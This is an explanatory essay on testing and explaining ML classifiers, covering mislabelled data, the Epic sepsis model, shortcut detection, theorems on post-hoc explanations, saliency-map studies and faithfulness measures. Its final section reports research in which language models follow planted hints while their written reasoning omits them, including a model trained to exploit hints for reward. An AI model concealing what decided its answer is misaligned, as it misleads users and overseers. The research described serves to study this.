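Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one can see a doctor easily and costs $10,000 a year, while the other cannot and costs $6,000. An algorithm that predicted both amounts exactly would make no errors on any test that used costs as labels, yet it would still give the second patient lower priority. Testing at another hospital wouldn't reveal the problem if that test also used costs as labels. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with the patients' actual health.

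Labels can also be incomplete. In the bone X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease were labeled abnormal. If a classifier correctly flagged one of the other 40%, that would count as an error.

Weld and Bansal's *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence* gives reasons to doubt even a model that scores 100% on its test. One, from Lipton, is that the score may leave out something people care about. In his example, an employer wants a hiring algorithm to consider productivity, ethics and the law. It is hard to write a loss that makes the right trade-off between the three, and a test can't measure criteria that nobody has written down.

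### A sepsis model in new hospitals

In 2018, the American software company Epic Systems released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when Wong and colleagues published the AUC of 0.63 cited earlier as an argument for external validation. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the study also found that the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its positive predictions were right. Results varied widely between places. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83.

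The change of hospital was probably not the only reason. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model also did poorly because its labels did not follow a clinical definition of sepsis and because it used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model that uses those orders can partly repeat what the doctors think. That would improve its test score without giving anyone an earlier warning.

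Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 to address these problems, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. When the new version predicted sepsis before doctors had ordered antibiotics or the relevant laboratory tests, its AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.90.

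The newer version of the sepsis model still raises many false alarms. At a threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

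The cases may also change because people react to the classifier. Weld and Bansal mention that spam filters lead spammers to write differently. A test set collected before the filter went into service contains none of these new messages.

### What testers have to suspect

People who favour testing can fairly reply that tests found most of these failures. London's proposals went well beyond a single held-out test, and checks of the sort he wanted exposed the hospital shortcut, the collapsed lungs without drains and the faults of the sepsis model. Most of the checks, though, require the tester to have some idea of what might be wrong:

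| Check | What it revealed | What the tester needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Compare results between groups | Poor detection of collapsed lungs without drains | A reason to separate the groups, and a label for each case |
| Test on data from elsewhere | Reliance on the hospital in pneumonia detection | A source that doesn't share the shortcut |
| Change one part of the input | Reliance on left-right markers in COVID-19 detection | A guess about which part matters |
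| Compare scores with another outcome | Use of cost in place of medical need | Doubt about the label, and a better measure |
| Monitor results in use | A decline after cases change | Reliable records of what happened |

The first three rows match the kinds of stress test that D'Amour and colleagues describe. They call them stratified, shifted and contrastive evaluations.

Testing a classifier on data from another hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there, even though this test seems to require the least foresight because the tester only has to find another hospital. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex from X-rays in both of their datasets. If COVID-19 were more common among men in both datasets, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test on outside data.

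Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, studied this problem in models that answer questions by finding a passage in a text. Researchers already knew several shortcuts that such models take, such as choosing words that stand close to the words of the question. The team ranked a number of popular models by how much they relied on five of these shortcuts, and then by their accuracy on various test sets. A correlation of 1 would mean that the most accurate models were always the ones that relied least on shortcuts:

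| Test set | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| Held-out questions from the training source (SQuAD) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Two of the five outside test sets were much worse at revealing shortcuts than ordinary held-out questions. To find out whether the sources shared shortcuts, the researchers trained new models on each outside set. These models relied on the same kinds of shortcut, and those trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA did so about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD. Yet TriviaQA was the best set for revealing shortcuts, so a tester can't judge a test set by how good it is for training. The study covers one task and only previously documented shortcuts.

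Monitoring has a different weakness because people may never learn the right answer. A bank finds out whether the applicants it accepted repay their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. If its classifier wrongly refuses a certain kind of applicant, the bank will have no repayment data from them to reveal the error. To detect the error, it would have to lend to some of them anyway or find out how they fared with other lenders.

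DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should require explanations as well as outside tests before they use such a system. In their study, heat maps highlighted the left-right markers, and the swapping experiment then confirmed that the markers affected the predictions. Explanations can therefore help researchers decide what to test for when they don't yet suspect a specific problem, although Zech and colleagues call heat maps and similar methods inexact.

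## Whether explanations made afterwards are true to the classifier

Someone with access to a classifier can check an explanation by experiment, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the left-right markers on X-rays. Most people who receive an explanation can't do this and have to infer the classifier's behaviour from the explanation itself, so it matters which inferences are safe. Researchers have studied this by proving theorems and by planting faults in classifiers.

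### What an explanation rules out

An explanation should reveal something about the classifier that the prediction alone does not. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) turn this into a definition in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. The definition starts with every function the classifier could be, given what people already know about it. If they know only that it is a decision tree, these are all the decision trees. An applicant's score rules out every function that would have given her a different score, and the explanation rules out every function it doesn't fit. F_predict is the set of functions left after the score, and F_explain is the set left after both the score and the explanation.

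The explanation is informative if it also narrows the predictions that the classifier could make for other people:

P( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

Here S is a random sample of other cases, and "F on S" means all the combinations of scores that functions in F could give to those cases. The symbol ⊊ means that the set on the left contains only some of the combinations in the set on the right. An uninformative explanation rules out no combination of scores for other applicants.

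This test is easy to pass, since an explanation only has to rule out something in a small region around the applicant. But a faithful explanation can still fail if it rules out nothing, as in "Your score was 0.23 because your score was 0.23."

Gradients fail when people know only that the classifier f is differentiable, meaning that its score has no jumps or corners. Suppose the bank reports the gradient for an applicant x₀. Someone suspects that the classifier scores everyone else quite differently, as another smooth function g would, although g gives x₀ the same score. To see whether the gradient refutes this, pick any number of other applicants and build a new function:

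1. Draw a ball around x₀ that is small enough to contain none of the others.
2. Use f in the inner half of the ball and g everywhere outside it.
3. Join the two smoothly in between.

The new function has the same score and gradient as f at x₀, and the same scores as g for everybody else. So the gradient at x₀ can't rule out g's predictions for everybody else, whatever they are.

Limiting the classifier's slope doesn't change this, because a tiny ripple can have any slope within the limit. For example, sin(1000x)/10,000 has a slope of 0.1 at x = 0 but never rises above 0.0001.

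A limit on curvature, or how fast the slope can change, does help. Suppose a classifier accepts anyone with a score above 0 and gives one applicant 0.5. Its slope is never more than 1 and changes by at most 0.2 per unit of distance. From the score alone, one can be sure only that the classifier accepts everybody within a distance of 0.5, because the score might fall as steeply as allowed in some direction. Now suppose the bank reveals that the slope at the applicant's position is 0.1. At distance r, the score can have fallen by at most

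0.1r + ½ · 0.2 · r²

The first term is the fall if the slope stays at 0.1, and the second allows for the slope getting steeper. The total reaches 0.5 when r is about 1.79, so the label is now certain up to more than three times the previous distance. A steep slope could also show where the label must change. If the slope were 1, the classifier would certainly refuse someone 0.53 units away directly downhill, and accept anyone up to 10 units away directly uphill.

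Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other explanations:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with limited slope | Functions with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees of limited depth, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
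| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth and all continuous functions, if it is merely some case with the other label | Trees of limited depth, or any of these functions if it is the nearest such case |

The result for SHAP assumes numerical features that vary continuously, so that two randomly chosen applicants never have exactly the same income. The Shapley values for x₀ then depend only on the average score and on the scores of cases that match x₀ exactly in at least one feature. A deep enough tree can put every other applicant in a region so small that it contains none of these cases, so it can give those applicants any scores without affecting the explanation.

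This holds even for additive models whose curves can jump freely. For such a model, Shapley values correctly show how far each curve, at the applicant's own values, is above or below its average, but a curve's height at an income of £30,000 does not determine its height at £30,001.

An anchor that is right for 95% of the cases it covers is wrong for the other 5%, and a deep tree can be built so that these exceptions include any finite list of applicants. A rule without exceptions would determine the label of every case it covers, but the software estimates a rule's precision from samples, so it can't guarantee that a rule has no exceptions.

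The nearest counterfactual is informative because every case closer to the applicant has her label. In practice, programs search for a close counterfactual without proving that it is the closest. Such a counterfactual can still be useful if the bank also reports its score and a limit on the score's slope. If the slope is at most 1 and the counterfactual scores −0.3, every case within 0.3 of the counterfactual shares its label.

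Where one explanation is uninformative, any finite number of them is too (for anchors, provided that the rules don't overlap). If a bank published the gradient for a million customers, everyone else's scores would still be undetermined.

I think this standard is too strict in one respect. It counts only what people can rule out with certainty, which would make a held-out test worthless too, since a deep tree can be right on 10,000 test cases and wrong on any other 10,000. Testing is useful because it supports a claim about the average error that is very probably true. Günther and colleagues leave similar probabilistic arguments about explanations to future work. Until somebody supplies one, a person who generalises from an explanation is assuming that the classifier is fairly simple near her own case.

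### Two banks with the same Shapley values

An attribution can be informative and still not answer the question an applicant cares about. Let Bank A use the earlier loan formula, and let Bank B use

risk = 0.2 + 0.7L + 0.5S − 0.5LS

where L is again a late payment and S a short credit history. Both banks refuse anyone whose risk is 0.6 or more.

| Late payment | Short history | Risk at Bank A | Risk at Bank B |
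|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The refused applicant, who has both problems, scores 0.9 at both banks. Her Shapley values, measured against an applicant with neither problem, are also the same at both: 0.45 for the late payment and 0.25 for the short history. Yet removing either problem would get her the loan at Bank A but not at Bank B, where a longer history alone wouldn't lower her score at all.

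She can infer from the Shapley values that a clean file has a risk of 0.2, and that a late payment alone is 0.2 riskier than a short history alone. But she can't tell from them whether fixing one problem would be enough.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this difficulty applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the input's score and the average score of the reference cases. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the number it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference case to the input.

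The researchers treat the user's question as a choice between two hypotheses, for example whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the score. The user looks at the attribution and picks one. For neural networks of reasonable size, no method of picking is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. This theorem requires the reference cases to include values outside the small range the user is asking about, which they nearly always do.

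A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the score is 0.2 at the reference value of 0 and 0.9 at the applicant's value of 1. A complete method must attribute the whole difference of 0.7 to that feature. But the score may rise to 1.0 when the feature is 0.8 and be falling when the feature reaches 1. Raising the feature further would then lower the score, despite the large positive attribution. The feature also gets an attribution of zero whenever the two scores are equal, even if the score is very sensitive to it near the applicant's value.

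Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who, in a study of clinical trials, took Shapley values close to zero to mean that some eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's measure of patient survival.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP usually misleads. For a linear model, SHAP gives the right answer. However, the researchers also found failures on average, for randomly chosen polynomial models and on eight standard datasets.

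Their remedy is to state the question precisely and run the classifier many times. A bank that wants to know whether another £2,000 of income would lower an applicant's risk can enter the higher figure and see whether the predicted risk falls. This can work better than more elaborate methods, although an applicant without access to the classifier can't do it. The gradient also avoids this theorem in one respect, because it is exactly right about an infinitesimal change. But as the ripple showed, that may not help with a change large enough for a person to make.

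### Heat maps and planted shortcuts

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a basic check on heat maps. The tester replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, which destroys what it has learned, and draws the map again. If the map looks much the same, it can't be showing what the network learned. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria report in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) that some kinds of map barely change.

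They also ran the check on two networks of their own, using Grad-CAM. This method takes the patterns that a late layer of the network has detected, weights each by its effect on the class score, and shows where they appear in the image. After the researchers randomised only the final layer, the correlation between the old and new maps was 0.03 for one network and −0.13 for the other. The maps for both networks therefore passed, which shows that they depend on the learned weights, but they could still highlight the wrong things.

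A stronger test uses a classifier with a known fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. One shortcut was a hospital tag added to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The others were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

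To confirm that a network had learned a shortcut, the researchers added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. If more than 85% of them switched to the class associated with the shortcut, they counted the network as faulty. They counted it as normal if the figure was below 10% for every class and all three shortcuts. They then compared explanations in three situations:

1. The user knows about the shortcut and examines images that contain it. A good explanation of the faulty network should highlight the shortcut.
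2. The user doesn't know about the shortcut and examines only images without it. A good explanation should look different for the faulty network than for the normal one, or nobody will suspect a problem.
3. The user examines images with the shortcut, but the network is normal. A good explanation shouldn't blame the shortcut.

When the user knew what to look for, feature attributions revealed the tag and the stripes but did less well with the blur. When the user didn't know, none of the methods could reliably reveal the problem. Attributions also tended to wrongly suggest that normal networks relied on a shortcut.

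The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some received a warning about possible shortcuts, and a control group saw predictions without explanations. Without the warning, no explanation method helped people detect the fault. With it, only one method did, and only for visible shortcuts. That method measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has named, so it works only for people who already have the right concept in mind.

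Heat maps seem to work best for a shortcut that people can see and would recognise as irrelevant. This may explain why these results seem to contradict the husky experiment, in which the students examined photographs that contained the snow, just as DeGrave and colleagues examined X-rays that contained the markers.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation separate faulty models from normal ones when the shortcut is unknown. It concludes, more hopefully, that some may be effective.

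Pooling many heat maps can reveal more than looking at them one at a time. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, describe a method for testing whether a network uses a suspected shortcut, such as a patient's sex:

1. Take the network under suspicion, and train two others. One does the same task but learns from data in which the label is about equally common in both sexes. The other predicts the patient's sex.
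2. Draw heat maps for all three networks on the same test images, divide each map into regions, and rank the regions by importance.
3. Combine the rankings over all the images, so that each network has one overall ranking.
4. Check whether the suspect network's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the balanced network's ranking does.

This worked on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. Nobody has to see the shortcut, which is useful because networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan and doctors generally can't. But somebody still has to suspect that the network uses sex and have a record of each patient's sex, much like in the comparisons between groups in ordinary testing. The method also gives evidence about the network as a whole, so it can't show whether sex affected one patient's diagnosis.

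All these experiments assume that whoever built the classifier wants to find its faults. Günther and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which Dylan Slack and others built classifiers to mislead LIME and SHAP.

### Heat maps at a new hospital

Hospitals often display a heat map next to a prediction, hoping doctors will notice when the network relies on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a reasonable-looking map indicates a correct prediction. They trained two networks of different designs on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, then tested them on new patients there, at Stanford Hospital in California, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The tests covered 25,554 X-rays with up to 12 possible findings on each, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network.

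They measured how reasonable a map looked by dividing the share of its highlighting that fell inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest took up. If the chest fills 60% of an image and contains 90% of the highlighting, the result is 1.5. Highlighting spread evenly over the image gives 1.

When a network reported a finding, it was often wrong. Depending on the network and the hospital, between 47% and 66% of its positive reports were false alarms. A useful warning sign should separate these from the correct reports. The table shows how often a correct report scored higher than a false alarm for one of the networks, a convolutional network called DenseNet-121, where guessing would give 0.5:

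| Possible warning sign | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the heat map falls on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| How far the score is above the threshold | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The heat map was useless at two of the three sites. For the other network, a vision transformer, the map was barely better than guessing at any of the three sites. The network's own score was a better guide at every site, though still not a very good one. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of DenseNet's reports with the highest scores lowered the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps lowered it only to 50.3%.

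Adding the heat map to an error detector based on the score hardly helped either. The researchers fitted the detector at the NIH, where, after adjusting for the score, false alarms had slightly more chest-centred maps than correct reports. The detector therefore learned to treat a chest-centred map as a sign of error. In Hanoi such maps pointed to correct reports instead, so including the heat map made the detector worse there. Much of this reversal probably came from differences in which findings the network reported at each hospital.

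The maps fail because a network that is confident about a tumour that isn't there has usually found strong evidence of one in the chest, where a real tumour would be. For a network like DenseNet, the full map behind Grad-CAM, including its negative values, also adds up to the class score, apart from a constant and a scale factor. It shows where in the image the score came from, but it doesn't provide an independent check on whether the score is right.

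This study shows that doctors shouldn't take a reasonable-looking map as evidence that a diagnosis is correct. It doesn't show that the maps were unfaithful, because a map can look reasonable and still accurately show which part of an image led to a mistake. The NIH labels came from a program that read doctors' reports, so some of the "false alarms" in that data were probably real findings. The study also summarised the maps in only one way and didn't test how radiologists would use them.

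### Disagreement about how to measure faithfulness

Different methods often highlight different things. Chapagai and colleagues measured how far the methods agreed about which maps were most centred on the chest. For DenseNet, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.79 depending on the hospital, but LIME's correlations with the two ranged from 0.06 to 0.45. For the vision transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately, and Grad-CAM differed from both. Measures of faithfulness also disagree, so they don't settle which method to believe.

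Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare three common criteria for judging whether an explanation is faithful to the classifier, in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Let s(x) be the classifier's score for the predicted class, and let R be the features that an explanation identifies as important.

Sufficiency measures how much the score falls when the classifier receives only those features:

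sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

A low value is better, because it means that the chosen features are nearly enough to produce the original score. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when the classifier receives everything except those features:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(all but R)

Here a high value is better, because it means that the score depended on the chosen features. Infidelity applies to attributions, which give each feature a number. It compares the change in score that the numbers predict with the actual change:

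infidelity = average of ( φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

In this formula, φ is the list of attributions and I is a change to the input, drawn from a set the evaluator chooses. Lower values are better.

Which explanation has the lower infidelity depends on which changes the evaluator makes. For the refused applicant at Bank A, the Shapley values were 0.45 and 0.25, while the linear fit that left out the farthest case gave 0.6 and 0.4. If the evaluator removes one problem at a time, her risk falls by exactly 0.6 or 0.4, so the linear fit has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 0.0225. If the evaluator removes both problems together, her risk falls by 0.7. The Shapley values predict this exactly, while the linear fit predicts a fall of 1.0 and has an infidelity of 0.09.

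Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their proof is a small model with four features, each of which is present or absent. The score is 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three attributions, and for sufficiency and comprehensiveness they use the two features with the largest numbers:

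| Attribution | Numbers for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Attribution A has no infidelity, because it correctly predicts the effect of removing each feature. But features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1, so A is the worst by sufficiency, and B is the best. C is the best by comprehensiveness. Every pair of measures ranks some two attributions in opposite orders. For example, A is better than B by infidelity but worse by sufficiency. The model isn't especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score. The measures disagree because the features work in combination.

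Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. A highlighted list of features might mean that these features were enough for the prediction, or that the prediction would have changed without them. A set of numbers might predict the effect of small changes or only rank the features. Someone has to decide what an explanation means before measuring whether it is faithful, and that decision depends on what people will use the explanation for. So the researchers don't conclude that two of the measures must be wrong.

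US law requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using an approved applicant as the reference and giving as reasons the factors with the largest Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of the law supports choosing a reference applicant who only just qualified, since the notice should explain why the lender refused this person instead of approving her.

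Combinations of factors are harder to treat. In one of their examples, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the record of the applicant's credit use were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

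Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example, but it fails when two problems are present and either alone is enough for a penalty. Changing only one then has no effect, so neither would appear as a reason. Each method gives a true account of something, and the law doesn't settle which method the notice should use.

A change in one of these measures also doesn't show that the classifier has changed in any other way. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, retrained a classifier of human rights cases with a penalty intended to reduce stereotyping. The sufficiency of its SHAP explanations got worse in all five training runs, while its accuracy and its differences between demographic groups stayed about the same. Auditors therefore need to measure a classifier's fairness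 directly.

### Uses that need no guarantee

Günther and colleagues deny that their theorems make post-hoc explanations useless. A developer looking for errors in a program or exploring a dataset can benefit from a hint that is sometimes wrong, because she can check it. If a heat map highlights a hospital tag, she can cover the tag and run the classifier again. If the hint was false, she loses a little time. The applicant can't check, and if she acts on a false hint, she may spend a year building up a longer credit history for nothing.

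The bank could give people in her position more information with the explanation. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a guarantee about how quickly it changes nearby. In the earlier example, the bank would report that the slope is 0.1 and that, within a distance of 2, it changes by no more than 0.2 per unit. People would then know that the label stays the same up to a distance of 1.79, even if the classifier is very complicated elsewhere.

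Running the classifier on nearby cases can't prove that guarantee, though, since the output might rise and fall sharply between any two of them. The developers would need to derive a limit from the weights or design the classifier to respect one. Some researchers already train networks with a built-in limit on their slope, but the theorem for gradients requires a limit on how fast the slope changes.

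This gives some support to Rudin's view that the bank should use a simpler model. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a classifier can have useful explanations for all its inputs only if it is already simple, and they regard their theorems as proof of one version of this. But "simple" in the theorems is a much weaker condition than "readable". A decision tree with 20 levels of questions can have more than a million end points, too many for anyone to read, yet SHAP and anchors are informative for trees limited to 20 levels. Some useful classifiers may be too large to read but simple enough to explain one case at a time. The theorems show that people would learn something from those explanations, but not how much.

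### The model and the world

People also use explanations to learn about the phenomenon a classifier was trained to predict. For instance, scientists train a network to forecast a disease, then use SHAP to find out which factors matter. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this inference would fail even with a perfect explanation.

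Testing shows that the model's predictions match what happens in the world, and a faithfulness check shows that the explanation matches the model. Neither shows that the model reaches its predictions in the way that the world produces the outcomes. Improving the explanation and doing more testing would not show this either, since they only give a more detailed picture of the model and better evidence about its predictions.

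A faithful explanation of a network trained on the pneumonia data might show that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of death. That would be true of the network, but a doctor who concluded that asthma protects people would be wrong.

Oh and Jin accept the reliabilist argument for believing a model's predictions, but deny that it supports claims about causes. An explanation can at most suggest a causal hypothesis, which scientists then have to judge against existing theory or test with an experiment.

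This matters less to the refused applicant if she only wants to know why the bank's classifier rated her high risk, because her question is about the classifier. But if the bank tells her to close two credit cards, doing so might lower her risk score without making her any more likely to repay the loan.

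## Whether reasons stated in words are the ones that decided

If the bank used a language model that wrote out its reasoning, the refused applicant might read that her late payment counted against her. The text could be clear and sensible yet omit the factor that decided the outcome, such as her age. To find out how often this happens, researchers added a factor they expected to influence a model, then checked whether its written reasoning mentioned that factor.

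### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models reasoning questions with a bias built into the prompt. Some prompts attributed an answer to an expert, and others contained worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The models gave the suggested answers more often, but their step-by-step reasoning didn't mention the suggestion, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*.

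Turpin's team also adapted 2,592 questions about stereotypes. According to *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which reuses them, each describes two people or groups who differ in one respect, such as age or religion, and asks about something the text never states. Models relied on social biases to answer, but their explanations did not mention those biases.

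In 2025, researchers at Anthropic measured how often reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, mention what changed their answer. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed an answer, checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer. In another experiment, a model learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, and its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

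Young repeated the main test on 12 models with published weights. He asked each one 498 questions, first without a hint and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging reliance on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

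DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. A second judging procedure gave different results on the very same texts:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword search, then three other models |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
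| "A Stanford professor believes this answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automatic grader expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search counted any mention of the professor as an acknowledgement, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's view. A model can mention the professor's opinion, appear to set it aside, and give the professor's answer anyway. These rates therefore depend on the wording of the hint and on the judge, and are not fixed properties of a model.

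By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their private reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in their final answers about 28.6%. For gpt-oss-120b, on which the larger gpt-oss-safeguard is based, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young asked the models only to choose an answer, so short final texts may explain part of the gap. Still, an applicant who received only the final text would rarely learn about the hint.

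In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model uses its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied greatly from task to task.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Tests with hints become less informative as newer models stop falling for them. They also concern only the factor that the researchers planted. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start instead from what a faithful explanation should make possible. If a model rates a patient as likely to have heart disease and cites his age, a reader should be better able to predict its answer for a similar but younger patient. The test goes as follows:

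1. A model receives a case, gives a yes-or-no answer and explains it.
2. The researchers take a second real case from the same dataset that differs from the first in no more than two features.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees both cases and the first answer. It predicts how the first model will answer the second case.
4. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
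5. The first model answers the second case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The researchers call their measure normalised simulatability gain, or NSG. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, then

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Suppose a predictor gets 80 of 100 cases right without explanations and 86 with them. Mistakes fall from 20 to 14, so the gain is 30%. A rise from 60 to 66 also means six fewer mistakes, but the gain is only 15% because there were 40 mistakes to begin with. The gain is negative if explanations make predictions worse.

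Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets covering heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees who quit, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about driving. Explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictors by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The normalised gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

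No explanation could have brought these gains to 100%, because a model may answer the same question differently on another try. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that even a predictor who always knew the model's most likely answer would gain 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% they measured. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%, so for both models most of the shortfall from 100% must have other causes. Gains also varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes, and some combinations of model and dataset showed no detectable benefit.

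Any sensible account of heart disease might help a predictor, even if it didn't describe how the model decided. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The replacements gave average gains of 28.0% to 33.2%, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points, which appeared in all five families, including Gemma 3, whose models do not reason before answering. The advantage therefore can't come entirely from access to a private chain of thought.

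The advantage is evidence that self-explanations contain something an outsider can't work out from one answer. But it is small. Outsiders achieved roughly nine tenths of the gain, presumably because language models often decide such cases for the usual reasons, which another language model can guess.

### Explanations that mislead every reader

Mayne and colleagues also counted cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, and between 5.8% and 8.8% for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models they report.

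One of these cases was a moral dilemma for a self-driving car, which would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that with equal numbers on each side it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. By that principle, the car should again have gone straight on, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the four men died both times. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Either explanation would have seemed reasonable by itself, and only the second case showed that the pedestrians' gender had mattered.

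Such failures did not usually follow this pattern. On the income data, predictors were misled more often when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. The researchers infer that the models mostly had trouble putting the relevant considerations into words and were not hiding a social bias. They also warn that their measure may give too little assurance where safety is critical, because a low average can hide a few serious cases.

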